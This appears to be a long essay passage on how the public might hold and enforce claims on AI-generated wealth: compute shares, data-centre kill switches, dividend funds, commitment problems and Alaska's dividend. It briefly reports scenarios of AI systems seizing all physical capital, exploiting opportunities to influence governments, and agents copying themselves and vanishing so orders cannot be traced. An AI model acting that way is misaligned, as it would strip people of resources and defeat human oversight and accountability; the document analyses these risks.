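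The fixed allocation's share falls by nine tenths in both cases, but the allocation may still be useful. A cooperative that needed 10 units to run its clinic could still run it, and better software might let it treat more patients with the same machines. But the controllers would feel the loss of those 10 units much less than before.

Growiec and colleagues make the same criticism of a fixed basic income, which they argue would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy. They also expect that once AI can do all essential work, AI software's share of the economy's income will fall towards zero, while the share going to physical capital such as chips and robots will rise towards 100%. If they are right, a percentage of all hardware is a far better long-term claim than a fixed number of tokens.

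A percentage claim has a different weakness, because the controllers have to keep adding to it as total computing power grows. To hold 1% after the expansion, the public would need another 90 units from the controllers, who could refuse to provide them while leaving the original 10 in place.

### Kill switches as a substitute for the strike

A claim on computing power mostly helps the public by giving it something to live on or work with, whereas a kill switch would help by letting the public impose a loss on the controllers. In Trammell and Ho's version, the owner of a machine could shut it down, quickly direct it, or even destroy it.

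Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might provide control over capital directly instead of giving people cash to buy it. Many people might save too little of the cash or invest it badly. The state might also be able to fit the switches more cheaply or quickly than millions of small shareholders could. Finally, widespread control might protect everyone, including people who never use it. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership would protect gun owners' neighbours from oppression. But an armed minority can also threaten its neighbours, and Trammell and Ho acknowledge "immense risks" if someone did a bad job of building destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure.

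Switching off computing power is easier than striking, and more dangerous. Stopping a factory once took thousands of people staying away day after day, and they could go back to work when the dispute ended. One person can press a switch in a second, by mistake or under threat. Unlike workers' ability to strike, control of the switch could also be stolen or hacked.

The law could give people the power to switch off data centres without any device. If data centres had to rent their operating permits from citizens, people could halt the machines by refusing to renew. Inspectors would then have to shut down any data centre that kept running without a permit, so this power would depend on the government's willingness to enforce the permits.

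### Who holds the switch

If citizens could switch off only the equipment they owned, a single angry or corrupt person could do little harm, but a small group could also achieve little. The head of Evolving Edge, one of the companies that run AI jobs on home computers, told reporters that his network could lose 100 of 250,000 machines "and it wouldn't matter". Large AI systems can likewise move work away from machines that fail. If the country's data centres normally ran at 80% of capacity, citizens could switch off 20% of the machines without reducing output, and would have to switch off 36% to cut output by a fifth.

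Citizens could instead share control of one large switch. Suppose 100 elected keyholders could shut down the country's main data centres if 60 of them agreed. The controllers could then prevent a shutdown by winning over 41 keyholders. Requiring 90 to agree would make a reckless shutdown less likely, but the controllers would need only 11 allies to block one. If only ten had to agree, bribery would be nearly useless as a defence, but any ten keyholders could threaten a shutdown to get what they wanted.

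A faction that gained enough keys might use them to demand money or political concessions from other citizens who relied on the same machines, rather than against the controllers. Devices that could direct equipment as well as stop it would be more dangerous, since whoever captured enough of them would become an AI controller. Individual switches limit what a faction can seize, and if the switches can only stop machines, the faction can do less with those it seizes. The controllers would also want to hold or disable the switches.

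### Whether the controllers would believe the threat

Citizens who switched off machines would lose dividends and services, just as strikers lose wages. Suppose the public would lose 6 from a stoppage and gain a single payment of 5. The controllers can refuse to pay, because they know the public would be worse off if it carried out the threat. If the same stoppage would win 2 a year for ten years, the public has good reason to go ahead, if it expects the controllers to keep the agreement. Strike threats are often credible because a few weeks without pay can secure higher wages for years.

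The public could make its threat to switch off machines more believable by choosing ones it did not need. Stopping the computers that train new models would hurt AI companies while leaving hospitals and payment systems running. But the companies could then move hospital records onto the machines that citizens could switch off. A rule requiring companies to run essential services on separate equipment would help, if someone could check where those services were running.

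A threat of short stoppages would also be more credible than a threat of complete shutdown, and the public could repeat the stoppages. A threat to destroy the equipment would be the least credible, because carrying it out would destroy the public's own property and much of the output in dispute, and leave the public with nothing to switch off afterwards.

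## How much a stake would pay

Citizens who switch off machines, or turn down an offer from the AI controllers, need something to live on until the dispute ends. Suppose a family of four spends $3,000 a month, has $6,000 in savings and loses all its other income when the dispute starts. Without a stake, it can hold out for two months. A stake that pays the family $343 a month adds about eight days. One that pays $2,000 a month lets it hold out for six months, and one that pays $3,000 a month lets it hold out for as long as the payments continue.

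This is a modest budget, since the US federal poverty line for a family of four was $32,150 in 2025, or about $2,700 a month. The formula 90*ps* + 5 assumes that the public can always afford to wait, but the first few hundred dollars a month would let a family with few savings wait only a little longer. A stake gives such a family a real choice only when the payments come close to covering its bills.

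### From trillions of dollars to a household's income

Roll Call reports that Sanders expects the first dividends from his bill to be about $1,000 per person a year. The United States had about 340 million people in 2024, according to the Census Bureau, so his estimate implies a fund of about $7 trillion if 5 per cent is paid out each year. That payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 per person, which is roughly $343 a month for a family of four.

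The companies would have to be worth about $14 trillion in total, because the bill would give the government half of each. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, SpaceX $1.95 trillion and Nvidia $3.6 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A half stake in all four would be worth about $4.3 trillion and pay about $630 per person, even with SpaceX's rocket business included. The rest would have to come from the AI operations of companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet, and those operations have no market price of their own.

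Paying every American $12,000 a year would cost about $4.1 trillion. Funding that at the same 5% would take about $82 trillion of assets, or 16 times the value of Apple, the most valuable company in the S&P 500 at the time.

The companies' own pledges are far smaller. N1's *Iznenadna darežljivost* (2026), a Croatian news report of 26 November, valued Anthropic's pledge at about $54 billion at market prices. CBS News' *Elon Musk and SpaceX pledge two shares per U.S. child* valued the SpaceX gift at about $18 billion, based on a share price of roughly $127. The table divides each stake equally among 340 million people, although only children would receive the SpaceX shares and Anthropic has not promised anyone an equal payment.

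| Stake | Paper value | Per person, once | Per person, each year at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX gift | $18 billion | $53 | $3 |
| Anthropic's pledge | $54 billion | $159 | $8 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $184 | $9 |
| Fund implied by Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |
| Fund paying $12,000 a year | $82 trillion | $240,000 | $12,000 |

Anthropic's board has the option to add shares to the company's pledge. If it added the maximum of 8% and the company tripled in value from its late-November level, the fund would hold 13% of the company, worth about $420 billion. The stake would still pay only about $62 per person a year.

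A small fund can matter more if its money goes to fewer people. Five per cent of $54 billion would pay $12,000 a year to 225,000 people, which might be enough to support the workers in one industry through a dispute.

A fund can also spend its capital, as a union does with its strike fund. If a $7 trillion fund could sell its assets at full price, it could pay every American $1,000 a month for about 20 months, longer than most disputes would last. The Sanders bill rules this out by forbidding payouts that require selling shares.

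### Paper value and spendable money

Even without that rule, the fund would struggle to find buyers. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market debut, the largest in history. To pay everyone $12,000 a year by selling shares, the fund would have to raise nearly that much every week. Prices would fall long before it had sold everything. If it received half the full price on average, the money would last ten months instead of 20.

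Dividends would let the fund pay people without selling shares, but fast-growing companies often pay none. Anthropic was still unprofitable when it went public and had committed about $900 billion to computing power and data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Shareholders in such a company may end up richer if it reinvests its spare cash, but a family in a dispute needs money for this month's rent. If the companies in a $7 trillion fund paid dividends of 1%, each person would receive about $17 a month.

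The paper value of a stake is unstable. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers thought Anthropic was worth up to $2 trillion in early October 2026, but some were considering $1.1 trillion in November. On its first trading day, the company briefly passed $2 trillion. It closed at about $1.3 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.8 trillion including those it may still have to issue, for example to employees. Over seven weeks, the value of a 5% stake therefore ranged from $55 billion to $100 billion, depending on the date and the method.

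A dispute between the public and the AI companies could cause such a fall. On 5 November, two days after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5%. *How much big tech firms that signed Trump AI deal lost* (Rahman, 2026) reported fears that the new Congress would scrutinise AI companies more closely and that data centre construction would stall. The new Congress had not yet met, and an actual shutdown of data centres would presumably alarm investors much more.

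*Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares lost 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November. That fall had several causes, including the sudden resignation of the company's chief executive, so it does not measure the effect of a political dispute. But if a dispute cut the value of a $7 trillion fund by the same percentage, a 5% payout would fall from $1,030 to about $540 per person. The Sanders bill would reduce this drop by basing the payout limit on the shares' average market value, although the companies would still have to pay enough dividends to cover the payouts.

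A falling share price would hurt the controllers too. Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the initial share price. If a dispute halved the price, they would lose $75 billion on paper, which would give them a reason to settle. But they could wait years for the price to recover, unlike a family that had to sell its shares to buy food.

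### What AI income could fund

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) calculates how productive AI would have to become before a government could afford to pay out 11% of GDP each year. In the United States in 2024, that share of GDP would have been enough to give every adult $12,000. The total is lower than the $4.1 trillion above because children receive nothing.

In Nayebi's model, machines can do 42% of the economy's tasks, people do the rest, and AI creates no new jobs. As AI makes the machines more productive at their tasks, more income goes to their owners. Operating and compliance costs take 60% of this income in the central case, and the government captures part of the remainder through taxes or public ownership. The transfer becomes affordable when

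required productivity = *k* × (*b* ÷ [*g*(1 − *c*)])⁰·⁶⁶.

Productivity here means how productive machines are at their tasks compared with automation before AI. The transfer's share of GDP is *b*, the government's share of AI income is *g*, the cost share is *c*, and *k* stands for the economy's other features, such as its savings rate. The exponent reflects how easily the economy can replace the tasks people do with the tasks machines do. Doubling the transfer raises the required productivity by about 58%.

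Nayebi estimates, from the effective US federal tax on corporate profits, that the government captures 14.5% of AI income. At that share, the machines would have to become 5.6 times as productive, or 4.8 to 7.6 times under different assumptions about costs. If the government captured a third, 3.2 times would be enough, and by the same formula about 1.6 times if it captured everything. Raising the share from 14.5% to a third therefore lowers the required productivity more than raising it from a third to 100%. A payment of $1,030 per person, about 1.2% of GDP, would need machines only about 1.3 times as productive, even if the government captured only 14.5%.

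These results depend on how much the government collects. Suppose it collects a third of AI income and pays each adult $12,000 a year. If AI companies then move their profits abroad or refuse to pay, and the government collects only a fifth as much, the payment falls to $2,400. The two parents in the family above would receive $400 a month instead of $2,000, and the family could hold out for a little over two months instead of six.

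Public ownership can replace some of the tax revenue. The United Arab Emirates' 9% federal corporate tax on its own would raise the required productivity to 7.7 times, but Abu Dhabi also has large state investment funds, whose returns increase the public's share. This increase depends on the government keeping its assets and continuing to receive the income from them.

Nayebi also finds that the transfer is easier to fund if a few companies dominate AI, because they earn larger profits for the government to capture. He does not recommend monopoly for this reason. A company with little competition would also be harder to bargain with, because neither the government nor the company's customers could easily switch suppliers.

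### Basic income and basic capital

People still do more than half of all tasks in Nayebi's model, so they would still earn wages and could strike. Growiec and colleagues also consider an economy in which machines can do every essential task, and they compare basic income with basic capital in both cases.

In the model, wages keep a stable share of income in the long run if some essential tasks still need people. Once AI can do all of those tasks, nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital. The model predicts the direction of these changes but not their size, so the figures in this table are only illustrative.

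| | Some tasks need people | AI can do every essential task |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | Almost none |
| Income from capital | 40 | Almost 300 |
| Basic capital: the public owns 10% of capital | 4 | 30 |
| Basic income from a 10% tax on capital income | 4 | 30 |
| Basic income fixed at 4 | 4 | 4 |

The basic capital stake pays more than seven times as much after full automation because output has tripled and capital earns a larger share of it. Yet people are worse off, because their income has fallen from 64, including wages, to 30. They would need to own about 21% of capital to keep their income at 64.

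Basic capital and the tax-funded basic income pay the same in the table, and in the model they have the same effect on the distribution of income. But only basic capital changes who owns the machines. The tax gives the original owners reasons to hide their capital, move it abroad or lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than their profits. If they avoided half the tax, the public would get 15 instead of 30.

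A tax on AI services, such as a charge on each token, might reduce inequality at first, but Growiec and colleagues expect it to lose its effect as software's share of income shrinks.

Basic capital needs no yearly decision about how much to pay, but it requires secure ownership. Growiec and colleagues assume that the owners of AI remain in control of it and that property rights hold. They also describe a future in which AI systems seize all physical capital. People's incomes might then be zero, whether they had once owned shares or received a basic income.

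### When AI companies fail

A stake that grows with AI also shrinks if AI disappoints. That loss matters less if machines cannot do the work, because employers then still need people, who keep their wages and their ability to strike. For this reason, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose work Growiec and colleagues discuss, regard basic capital partly as insurance against uncertainty about how AI will develop.

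The insurance works badly if the public owns the wrong company. In December 2026, NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* reported that OpenAI's revenue had been flat at $50 billion a year for two months, nearly 20% below the company's target. On 4 December, as the news pushed down the shares of chipmakers and data-centre companies, Anthropic's shares briefly reached their highest level since the company's debut (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia plunges 8.3% as AI stocks trigger fresh Wall Street sell-off*). A 5% stake in OpenAI alone could become worthless while its competitors' models went on replacing workers, and a child with two SpaceX shares faces the same risk.

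Even a stake in every AI company could pay little if cheap open models drove down prices across the industry. The gains would go to the businesses that use AI and to their customers. A fund that owned shares across the economy would receive some of those gains, but it would grow more slowly than an AI fund if AI companies kept the gains as profit.

Employment and AI share prices can also fall at the same time. Data released on the day of the December sell-off showed that American employers had cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000. One weak month does not show that problems in the AI industry were costing people their jobs. But if a collapse in AI investment caused a recession, many families would lose both wages and dividends, leaving them little to live on during a dispute.

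## Who would enforce the claim

If a company refuses to pay a citizen's dividend, someone else has to make it pay. Suppose a nurse owns shares in an AI company that is in a dispute with the public. Her dividend depends on five things. A register has to record that she owns the shares, the company's accounts have to report its earnings accurately, and its board or a legislature has to decide on a payout. If the company still doesn't pay, a court has to be able to rule against it, and officials have to enforce the ruling, for example by taking the money from the company's bank account.

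Suppose each of the five links has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others. The enforcement probability *p* is the chance that all five hold, which is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If each link has a 70% chance, *p* is only about 0.17. In the hypothetical country, a public with a 5% stake would get 7.7 in the first case and 5.8 in the second, compared with 9.5 if payment were certain.

### When one actor can influence every link

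Multiplying the five figures makes sense if the links fail through unrelated accidents, such as a clerk losing a record in the same year that an auditor misses a false entry. But in a dispute with the AI controllers, several links could fail for the same reason. A ministry that keeps the share register, appoints the judges and commands the police could break most of them with a few orders. A company might do the same less openly if the register, the auditors and the courts all relied on its AI model.

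A good record in ordinary years is weak evidence about this risk. Suppose each of the five links normally holds 98% of the time, so *p* is about 0.90. Suppose also that in a serious dispute, there is a 40% chance that the controllers gain influence over all five links and stop every payment. *p* then falls to about 0.54. Even if the nurse's dividends had arrived on time for twenty years, she would have little more than an even chance of receiving them during a dispute, when she needed the money to hold out.

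A common cause can make *p* higher than the product of the links' separate probabilities. If five links each held seven times in ten and always held or failed together, *p* would be 0.7, rather than the 0.17 expected if they were independent. But extra safeguards would then add much less. With independent links, a second court that could hear the case whenever the first one failed would raise the reliability of the court link from 0.7 to 0.91, and *p* from 0.17 to 0.22, but it would add nothing if the same minister controlled both courts.

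The controllers also need to block only one step in enforcing the claim, and they can choose the easiest. Honest judges cannot help the nurse if the company's accounts show no profit and nobody can prove otherwise.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that institutions may not reliably keep one another in check, because the connections that let a government restrain companies also let companies influence the government. Its example is the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to shape policy and public attitudes. Many governments eventually taxed and restricted tobacco, so this kind of influence can fail. However, the paper suggests that AI systems might be better than people at finding and exploiting opportunities for such influence. It also expects AI to take on more legal work, perhaps including drafting laws and deciding cases. The nurse might then need an AI system, possibly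 one supplied by the company she wanted to sue, to understand the law behind her own claim.

### Emptying a claim without abolishing it

The controllers can also leave the claim in place but reduce its value. Suppose an AI company is worth 100 and the public owns 5% of it, a stake worth 5. The insiders who run the company then issue themselves as many new shares as already exist and pay nothing for them. The public still has the same number of shares, but they are now 2.5% of the company and worth 2.5.

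The insiders could instead move half the business, without paying for it, to another company they own. The public would still own 5%, but of a company worth 50, so its stake would again be worth 2.5. If the insiders did both, the stake would be worth 1.25.

The harm comes from the insiders not paying for their new shares. If they had paid 100, the company would be worth 200 and the public's 2.5% would still be worth 5, although the public's share of the votes would still have halved.

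A transfer can also look like ordinary business. Suppose the company makes a profit of 10 a year and rents its computing power from a firm that the insiders own. If the firm raises the rent by 8, the company's profit falls to 2 and the public's 5% share falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The company can still pay every dividend it declares, and the register is still accurate. In the bargaining formula, *p* could stay at 1 even though the stake covers less output. Revenue from a 5% tax on the company's profits would fall by the same amount.

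Insiders could dilute the public's stake slowly enough to avoid a public dispute. If they issued themselves free shares equal to 10% of the existing shares every year, the public's stake would fall from 5% to about 2.6% in seven years.

A new share issue appears in the register, but an unfair transfer of assets can be harder to prove. To decide whether a transfer was unfair, a court needs to know what the asset was worth and who ordered the transfer. An AI model that nobody has offered for sale has no market price. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) explains how hard it could become to identify who gave the order once AI agents act for companies. The agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish, so an investigator might find the payment without finding the person behind it.

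Shareholders can challenge such a deal only if they notice it, can pay for a lawsuit and own enough shares to bring one. Small shareholders in a Texas company might not own enough. The Sanders bill's rule on new shares would protect the Treasury against dilution but would not stop the company from paying too much rent.

### Promises made while the public is strong

Controllers who sincerely promise a dividend today may have good reason to break the promise later. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson found a similar problem in nineteenth-century Europe. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they argue that ruling elites feared revolution and gave the vote to poorer people, who would then tax them, because nobody would have believed a promise of future payments from an elite that kept all political power.

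In their model, the poor can overthrow the elite in some years but not in others. The elite can offer transfers when the threat is real, but they have no reason to continue them once it has passed. For example, suppose poor people have 40 a year without transfers and 70 with the largest transfers the elite can make. After a revolution, which destroys part of the economy, they would have 60.

If revolution is possible in four years out of five, the poor receive transfers often enough to average about 64 a year, after discounting later years by 5% each, so they accept. If it is possible in only one year out of twenty, they average about 43, so they revolt unless the elite give them the vote. With the vote, the poor can set the taxes themselves, since they are the majority, and have 70 every year.

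A public that can often threaten the elite may therefore be less likely to win the vote, because it can trust the elite to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party at the time, created a welfare state.

The outcome is less clear in cases between these two examples. If poor people expected to gain the right to vote at the next threat, they might accept one more year of transfers now, and the elite could delay granting it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) revised their original result in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) responds by treating democratisation as a matter of degree. Under either change, the elite still loses its reason to pay when the threat ends.

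AI could make this difficulty worse. Cheap surveillance and automated policing would make successful revolts rarer, so the public would have less reason to trust a promise of transfers. Even the vote might protect people less than it does in the model, where the elite can never take it back. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that excluding people from politics is difficult once they have formed parties. It would presumably be easier for controllers who did not need those people's work, taxes or military service.

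The model also assumes that the poor act together and that every attempted revolution succeeds. Historians have attributed the extension of the vote to other causes, including changing values, competition between elite factions and pressure from the middle class. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these contributed but consider the threat of revolution the main reason in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

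By this reasoning, a stake that only entitles the public to income is more like the elite's transfers, because whoever controls the machines still decides each year whether to pay. A stake that gives the public lasting control over the machines is more like the vote.

### When one side is losing power

The political scientist Robert Powell found the same problem behind coups, civil wars and wars between states. In *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), he shows that two sides can end up in a costly fight even if each knows exactly how strong the other is. This happens when one side's power is about to grow quickly and that side cannot commit to how it will behave afterwards.

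Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the condition in a simple form. Let *B* be the value today of everything the two sides could share, now and in the future. Let *M*ₚ and *M*꜀ be what the public and the controllers could each secure by fighting, and let δ be the value today of 1 received next year. If the controllers are the side gaining power, bargaining fails when

δ*M*꜀(next year) − *M*꜀(now) > *B* − *M*꜀(now) − *M*ₚ(now).

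The left side is the growth in the controllers' power. The right side is what the two sides save by not fighting.

Suppose output is 100 a year for ever and δ is 0.95, so *B* is 2,000. A fight, such as a long shutdown or an attempt to nationalise the AI companies, would destroy a fifth of this and leave 1,600 for the winner. The public has a 60% chance of winning now but only 10% next year, when the controllers will have finished automating the police.

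Fighting now is worth 960 to the public and 640 to the controllers, and peace would save 400. Next year the controllers' prospects will be worth 1,440, or 1,368 today, which is 728 more than they can expect from fighting now. Because this gain is larger than the 400 saved by peace, no promise can prevent a fight. The controllers could hand over all of this year's output, but from next year they would never accept less than the 1,440 they could win. The most they can credibly offer the public is therefore 632 in total, less than the 960 it can expect from fighting.

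If the public's chance of winning were going to fall only to 50%, the controllers could credibly offer up to 1,240, and the two sides could reach a deal.

A slower loss of power can still leave the public with very little. Powell describes a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which two states bargain over territory and each concession makes the stronger one a little more powerful. If power shifts smoothly, the weaker state never fights, because at every step giving up slightly more land is no worse than going to war. If automation likewise weakened the public a little each year, the public might never find that year's small cut to the dividend worth fighting.

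The public's strength can fade even if technology doesn't change. In *Crisis without Collapse*, the independent researcher Murat Ova (2026) models a population that revolts only after a sharp fall in living standards and gets used to the loss over time. Ova estimates that a revolt remains possible for roughly four to nine years. Controllers facing an angry population could promise a generous dividend and wait for the anger to pass.

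### When it pays to stop paying

Suppose the controllers owe the public 5 a year forever. At a discount rate of 5%, ending the payment would save them 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100 in today's money. They will therefore keep paying only while breaking the promise would cost them at least 100. The losses could come from fines, departing customers, strikes, riots or higher interest rates from lenders who no longer trust them.

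A larger stake needs stronger enforcement because the controllers gain more by ending it. If the payment grows with the economy, they gain even more.

| Payment next year | Saving if the payment never changes | Saving if it grows by 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 250 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 45 | 900 | 2,250 |

The right-hand column shows a disadvantage of percentage stakes, which grow with AI output. A penalty large enough to protect a fixed payment may be too small to protect a growing one.

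The penalty also has to be likely. If a court can fine the controllers 400 but succeeds only one time in four, the expected cost is 100, just enough to protect a payment of 5 a year. Heavier fines can make up for weak enforcement only up to a point, because the controllers cannot lose more than everything they own. If they stood to lose all of it and enforcement had a one-in-four chance of succeeding, they would honour a stake of up to 25% of their output and repudiate anything larger. A 50% stake would need at least an even chance of enforcement.

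The claim is also worth less if the public's power to enforce it will fade. Suppose ending the payment of 5 would cost the controllers 200 today, while the public is strong, but only 40 after ten years. The payments promised for ever would then stop after ten years. They would be worth about 39 to the public instead of 100, so a public that gave up something worth 60 for them would have made a bad deal.

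The controllers could also reduce the payment instead of ending it. Cutting it from 5 to 4.5 saves them 10. If organising a protest would cost the public 15, the public loses less by accepting the cut, and the controllers can make another cut later. A public known for resisting small cuts could deter them, but it would have to act together each time. Ova argues that personalised news feeds make this harder. Protesters in a city square can see that others share their grievance, but millions of people reading separate feeds on their phones can have the same complaint without knowing that anyone else would act on it.

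Controllers may avoid the problem by opposing the offices that would collect the money. The University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* points out that Acemoglu and Robinson assume the power to tax already exists. It cites the economists Tim Besley and Torsten Persson, who note that a ruling elite may choose not to build an effective tax system if it expects the system to redistribute its own income. AI companies could likewise lobby against funding auditors and share registers years before anyone was due a dividend.

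### Private controllers and an independent state

The public's position is strongest when private companies run the machines and the government does not depend on them. Such a government can fine a company that withholds a dividend, seize its accounts, cancel its permits and prosecute its directors. Breaking the promise could easily cost the company more than 100. The company's best options would be to hide profits, move assets or delay the case, so enforcement would probably be most vulnerable to dishonest accounts.

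Arbel and colleagues rely on this kind of political control when they discuss the danger of an AI oligarchy. They note that people could still elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a strong reply as long as the government can act on what voters want.

A government may be formally independent of the AI companies but unable to manage without them. Suppose the tax office, the hospitals and the army all use one company's AI systems, and losing those systems would cost the country 150. The government would hesitate to enforce a claim worth 100 if the company could shut the systems off in response. It could act more freely if it had a second supplier, or if the company would lose too much by cutting off its largest customer.

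### Controllers who have captured the state

Controllers capture the state when they can choose or direct the people who are supposed to regulate them. They might do this by funding candidates, offering officials well-paid jobs or supplying the advice ministers rely on. If escaping the claim is worth 100 to them, they could gain by spending any amount less than 100 on it. A stake that paid 45 a year would raise that limit to 900, so a large stake could give controllers more reason to capture the state and make the stake worthless. Each citizen would lose only a tiny part of the total and would have little reason to spend much defending the claim.

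After the capture, the nurse might still own her shares, and the constitution might still forbid the government to take them without compensation. But a judge who owed their job to the controllers might rule that the company had treated her fairly. Shares would then lose most of their advantage over a tax-funded payment, since both would depend on the same people.

The controllers might continue to pay something, as the elite do in Acemoglu and Robinson's model when transfers are the cheapest way to prevent a revolution. The payment would then depend on how much trouble the public could cause, not on what percentage it owned. If avoiding unrest were worth 2 a year to the controllers, the public might receive 2 whether its stake was 5% or 50%.

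Human officials limit this kind of control because a clerk can leak the real accounts and a police officer can refuse to break up a protest. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments will be tempted to replace such people with AI systems, which would not defy orders out of personal conviction if the government succeeded in controlling them. Whoever controlled those systems would then control enforcement as well.

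### A government that is itself the controller

If a government runs the machines directly, citizens have no separate company to sue and no separate government to help them. The same government would keep the register, prepare the accounts, decide the payout, appoint the judges and command the officials who enforce court rulings.

Elections could still make the government pay the dividend. Suppose the country's leaders value holding office at 300 and the savings from ending the dividend at 100. If ending it would make them 50 percentage points more likely to lose the next election, their expected loss would be 150, and they would keep paying. If they controlled the news and the electoral commission, ending it might make them only 20 points more likely to lose, an expected loss of 60, and they would stop paying. Leaders might also value the savings at less than 100, because they cannot simply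 keep public money for themselves as a company's owners can keep its profits.

A government can also withhold payments selectively. Stopping dividends to a few thousand critics would save almost no money but would warn everyone else. A private company could do the same to its shareholders only if a court let it treat holders of identical shares differently.

The hypothetical country combines these cases, because a ministry and several companies control its machines together. Either side might enforce the public's claim against the other if they disagreed, but if they worked together, the public would face the same problem as under a captured state.

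### Whether payments would outlast the need for workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* takes the pessimistic view that governments look after their people mainly because they need them. On this view, once AI removes that need, elections may continue but matter less, and a government loses little by reducing people's rights or services.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes a similar argument about oil states. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments earn money from oil instead of from citizens' work. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for extensive public services. Oman and Equatorial Guinea have had similar resource income per person, but by 2010 Oman had reduced child deaths to 9 per 1,000 births, while Equatorial Guinea's rate was still above 100.

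Oil income therefore does not have to lead to neglect. Oman's example is only partly reassuring, however, because one explanation for the Gulf monarchies' generous welfare systems is that their rulers feared revolt. If so, people whose work the government did not need could still deter neglect because they might revolt. Automated security forces could remove that deterrent too.

Trammell and Ho think the pessimistic view is too fatalistic. They note that rich countries already support many people whose labour earns little, and they explain why the wealthy might uphold rules that cost them money. When one rich citizen cheats on taxes, the others in effect punish him, because their taxes pay for the courts and officials who pursue him. The others keep paying because they would be punished the same way if they stopped.

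For example, suppose five AI owners each pay 1 a year towards a citizens' dividend. An owner who stopped paying would save 20 in today's money. But if the other four then refused to trade with that owner or defend the owner's property, and this cost the owner 30, stopping would leave the owner 10 worse off. The dividend could therefore last indefinitely even if its recipients had no power.

But the five owners could also agree to stop together, which would save them 100 in total and leave nobody to punish them. Trammell and Ho warn that a shock or a renegotiation among the wealthy could end the "philanthropic equilibrium" they describe, in which the owners cooperate with one another only if all of them give to the rest of the population. They concede that people might want a stronger guarantee than a "carefully constructed game among the wealthy".

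Public ownership might make such a renegotiation harder. If citizens hold the same kind of shares as everyone else, a court that cancelled theirs would set a precedent that could threaten other owners. A smaller AI company might defend the nurse's dividend because it feared that a larger rival would use the precedent against it. However, the other owners could try to write a rule that applied only to shares the public had received for free. The precedent protects citizens only if those owners doubt that the rule would stay limited to such shares.

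Ova's figures support the view that politics has a large influence on transfers. Before taxes and benefits, the United States, Britain and Finland had almost the same income inequality in 2019, with Gini coefficients between 0.505 and 0.512 on a scale where 0 means that everyone has the same income. After taxes and benefits, the coefficients were 0.395 in the United States, 0.366 in Britain and 0.273 in Finland. Ova cautions that differences in pensions and employment partly explain why the first figures are so similar. All three governments still depended on workers, so the comparison shows how much their policies could differ, but not whether any of those policies would last if that dependence ended.

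Ova also calls the welfare state a "commitment technology". A pension system makes a promise harder to break because it has staff, records and millions of recipients who would notice a missed payment. But the staff and recipients protect it only while politicians have reason to fear them.

For the pessimists to be right, the need for people's labour must matter more than laws, habits and votes, and AI must replace soldiers and officials as well as ordinary workers. The controllers must also cooperate well enough that none seeks the public's support against the others. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume that AI progress continues without interruption. Voters who saw their influence shrinking might interrupt it while they still could.

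Trammell and Ho's more hopeful view holds only if elections still decide who governs, or if the owners cannot safely cancel the public's claims while keeping their own. Rich countries' support for pensioners and disabled people does not show that transfers would continue in a dispute where the people paying for them had nothing to lose by stopping.

*Position* concludes that governments should tax AI tokens now, before they lose the incentive. Acting early makes sense because the public can demand better terms while employers and governments still need it. But if the tax cost AI companies 5 a year, repealing it 20 years later would still be worth 100 to them, and by then the public might no longer be able to make repeal cost them that much.

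## What happened to earlier public dividends and shares

In the early 1980s, Alaska promised its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth, and by 2016 the promise had become expensive to keep. Norway, Russia, Hungary and Poland have also held or distributed large pools of assets on the public's behalf, and in 1971 the US Congress gave Alaska's Native peoples shares in their own companies. These cases show what happened to such claims once someone powerful had a reason to change them.

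### Alaska: a protected fund and an unprotected dividend

In 1976, Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties, including those from oil, and similar income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state can invest the fund's principal but cannot spend it unless voters amend the constitution again.

An ordinary law governs the dividend, which began in 1982. Its formula takes 21% of the fund's net income over the past five years and divides half of that equally among eligible residents. If the fund earned $4 billion in each of the five years, the dividend would total $2.1 billion, or about $3,300 for each of 630,000 people. An earlier version would have paid long-standing residents more, but the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982.

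For more than three decades, Alaska's legislature approved the full dividend required by the formula. Then oil prices collapsed, leaving the state with a large deficit. In 2016 the legislature again approved the full amount, about $1.36 billion, but Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut it to $696 million. Overriding the veto would have taken three quarters of all legislators, and they met that July without voting on an override. Each recipient got $1,022, about half of what the formula would have paid.

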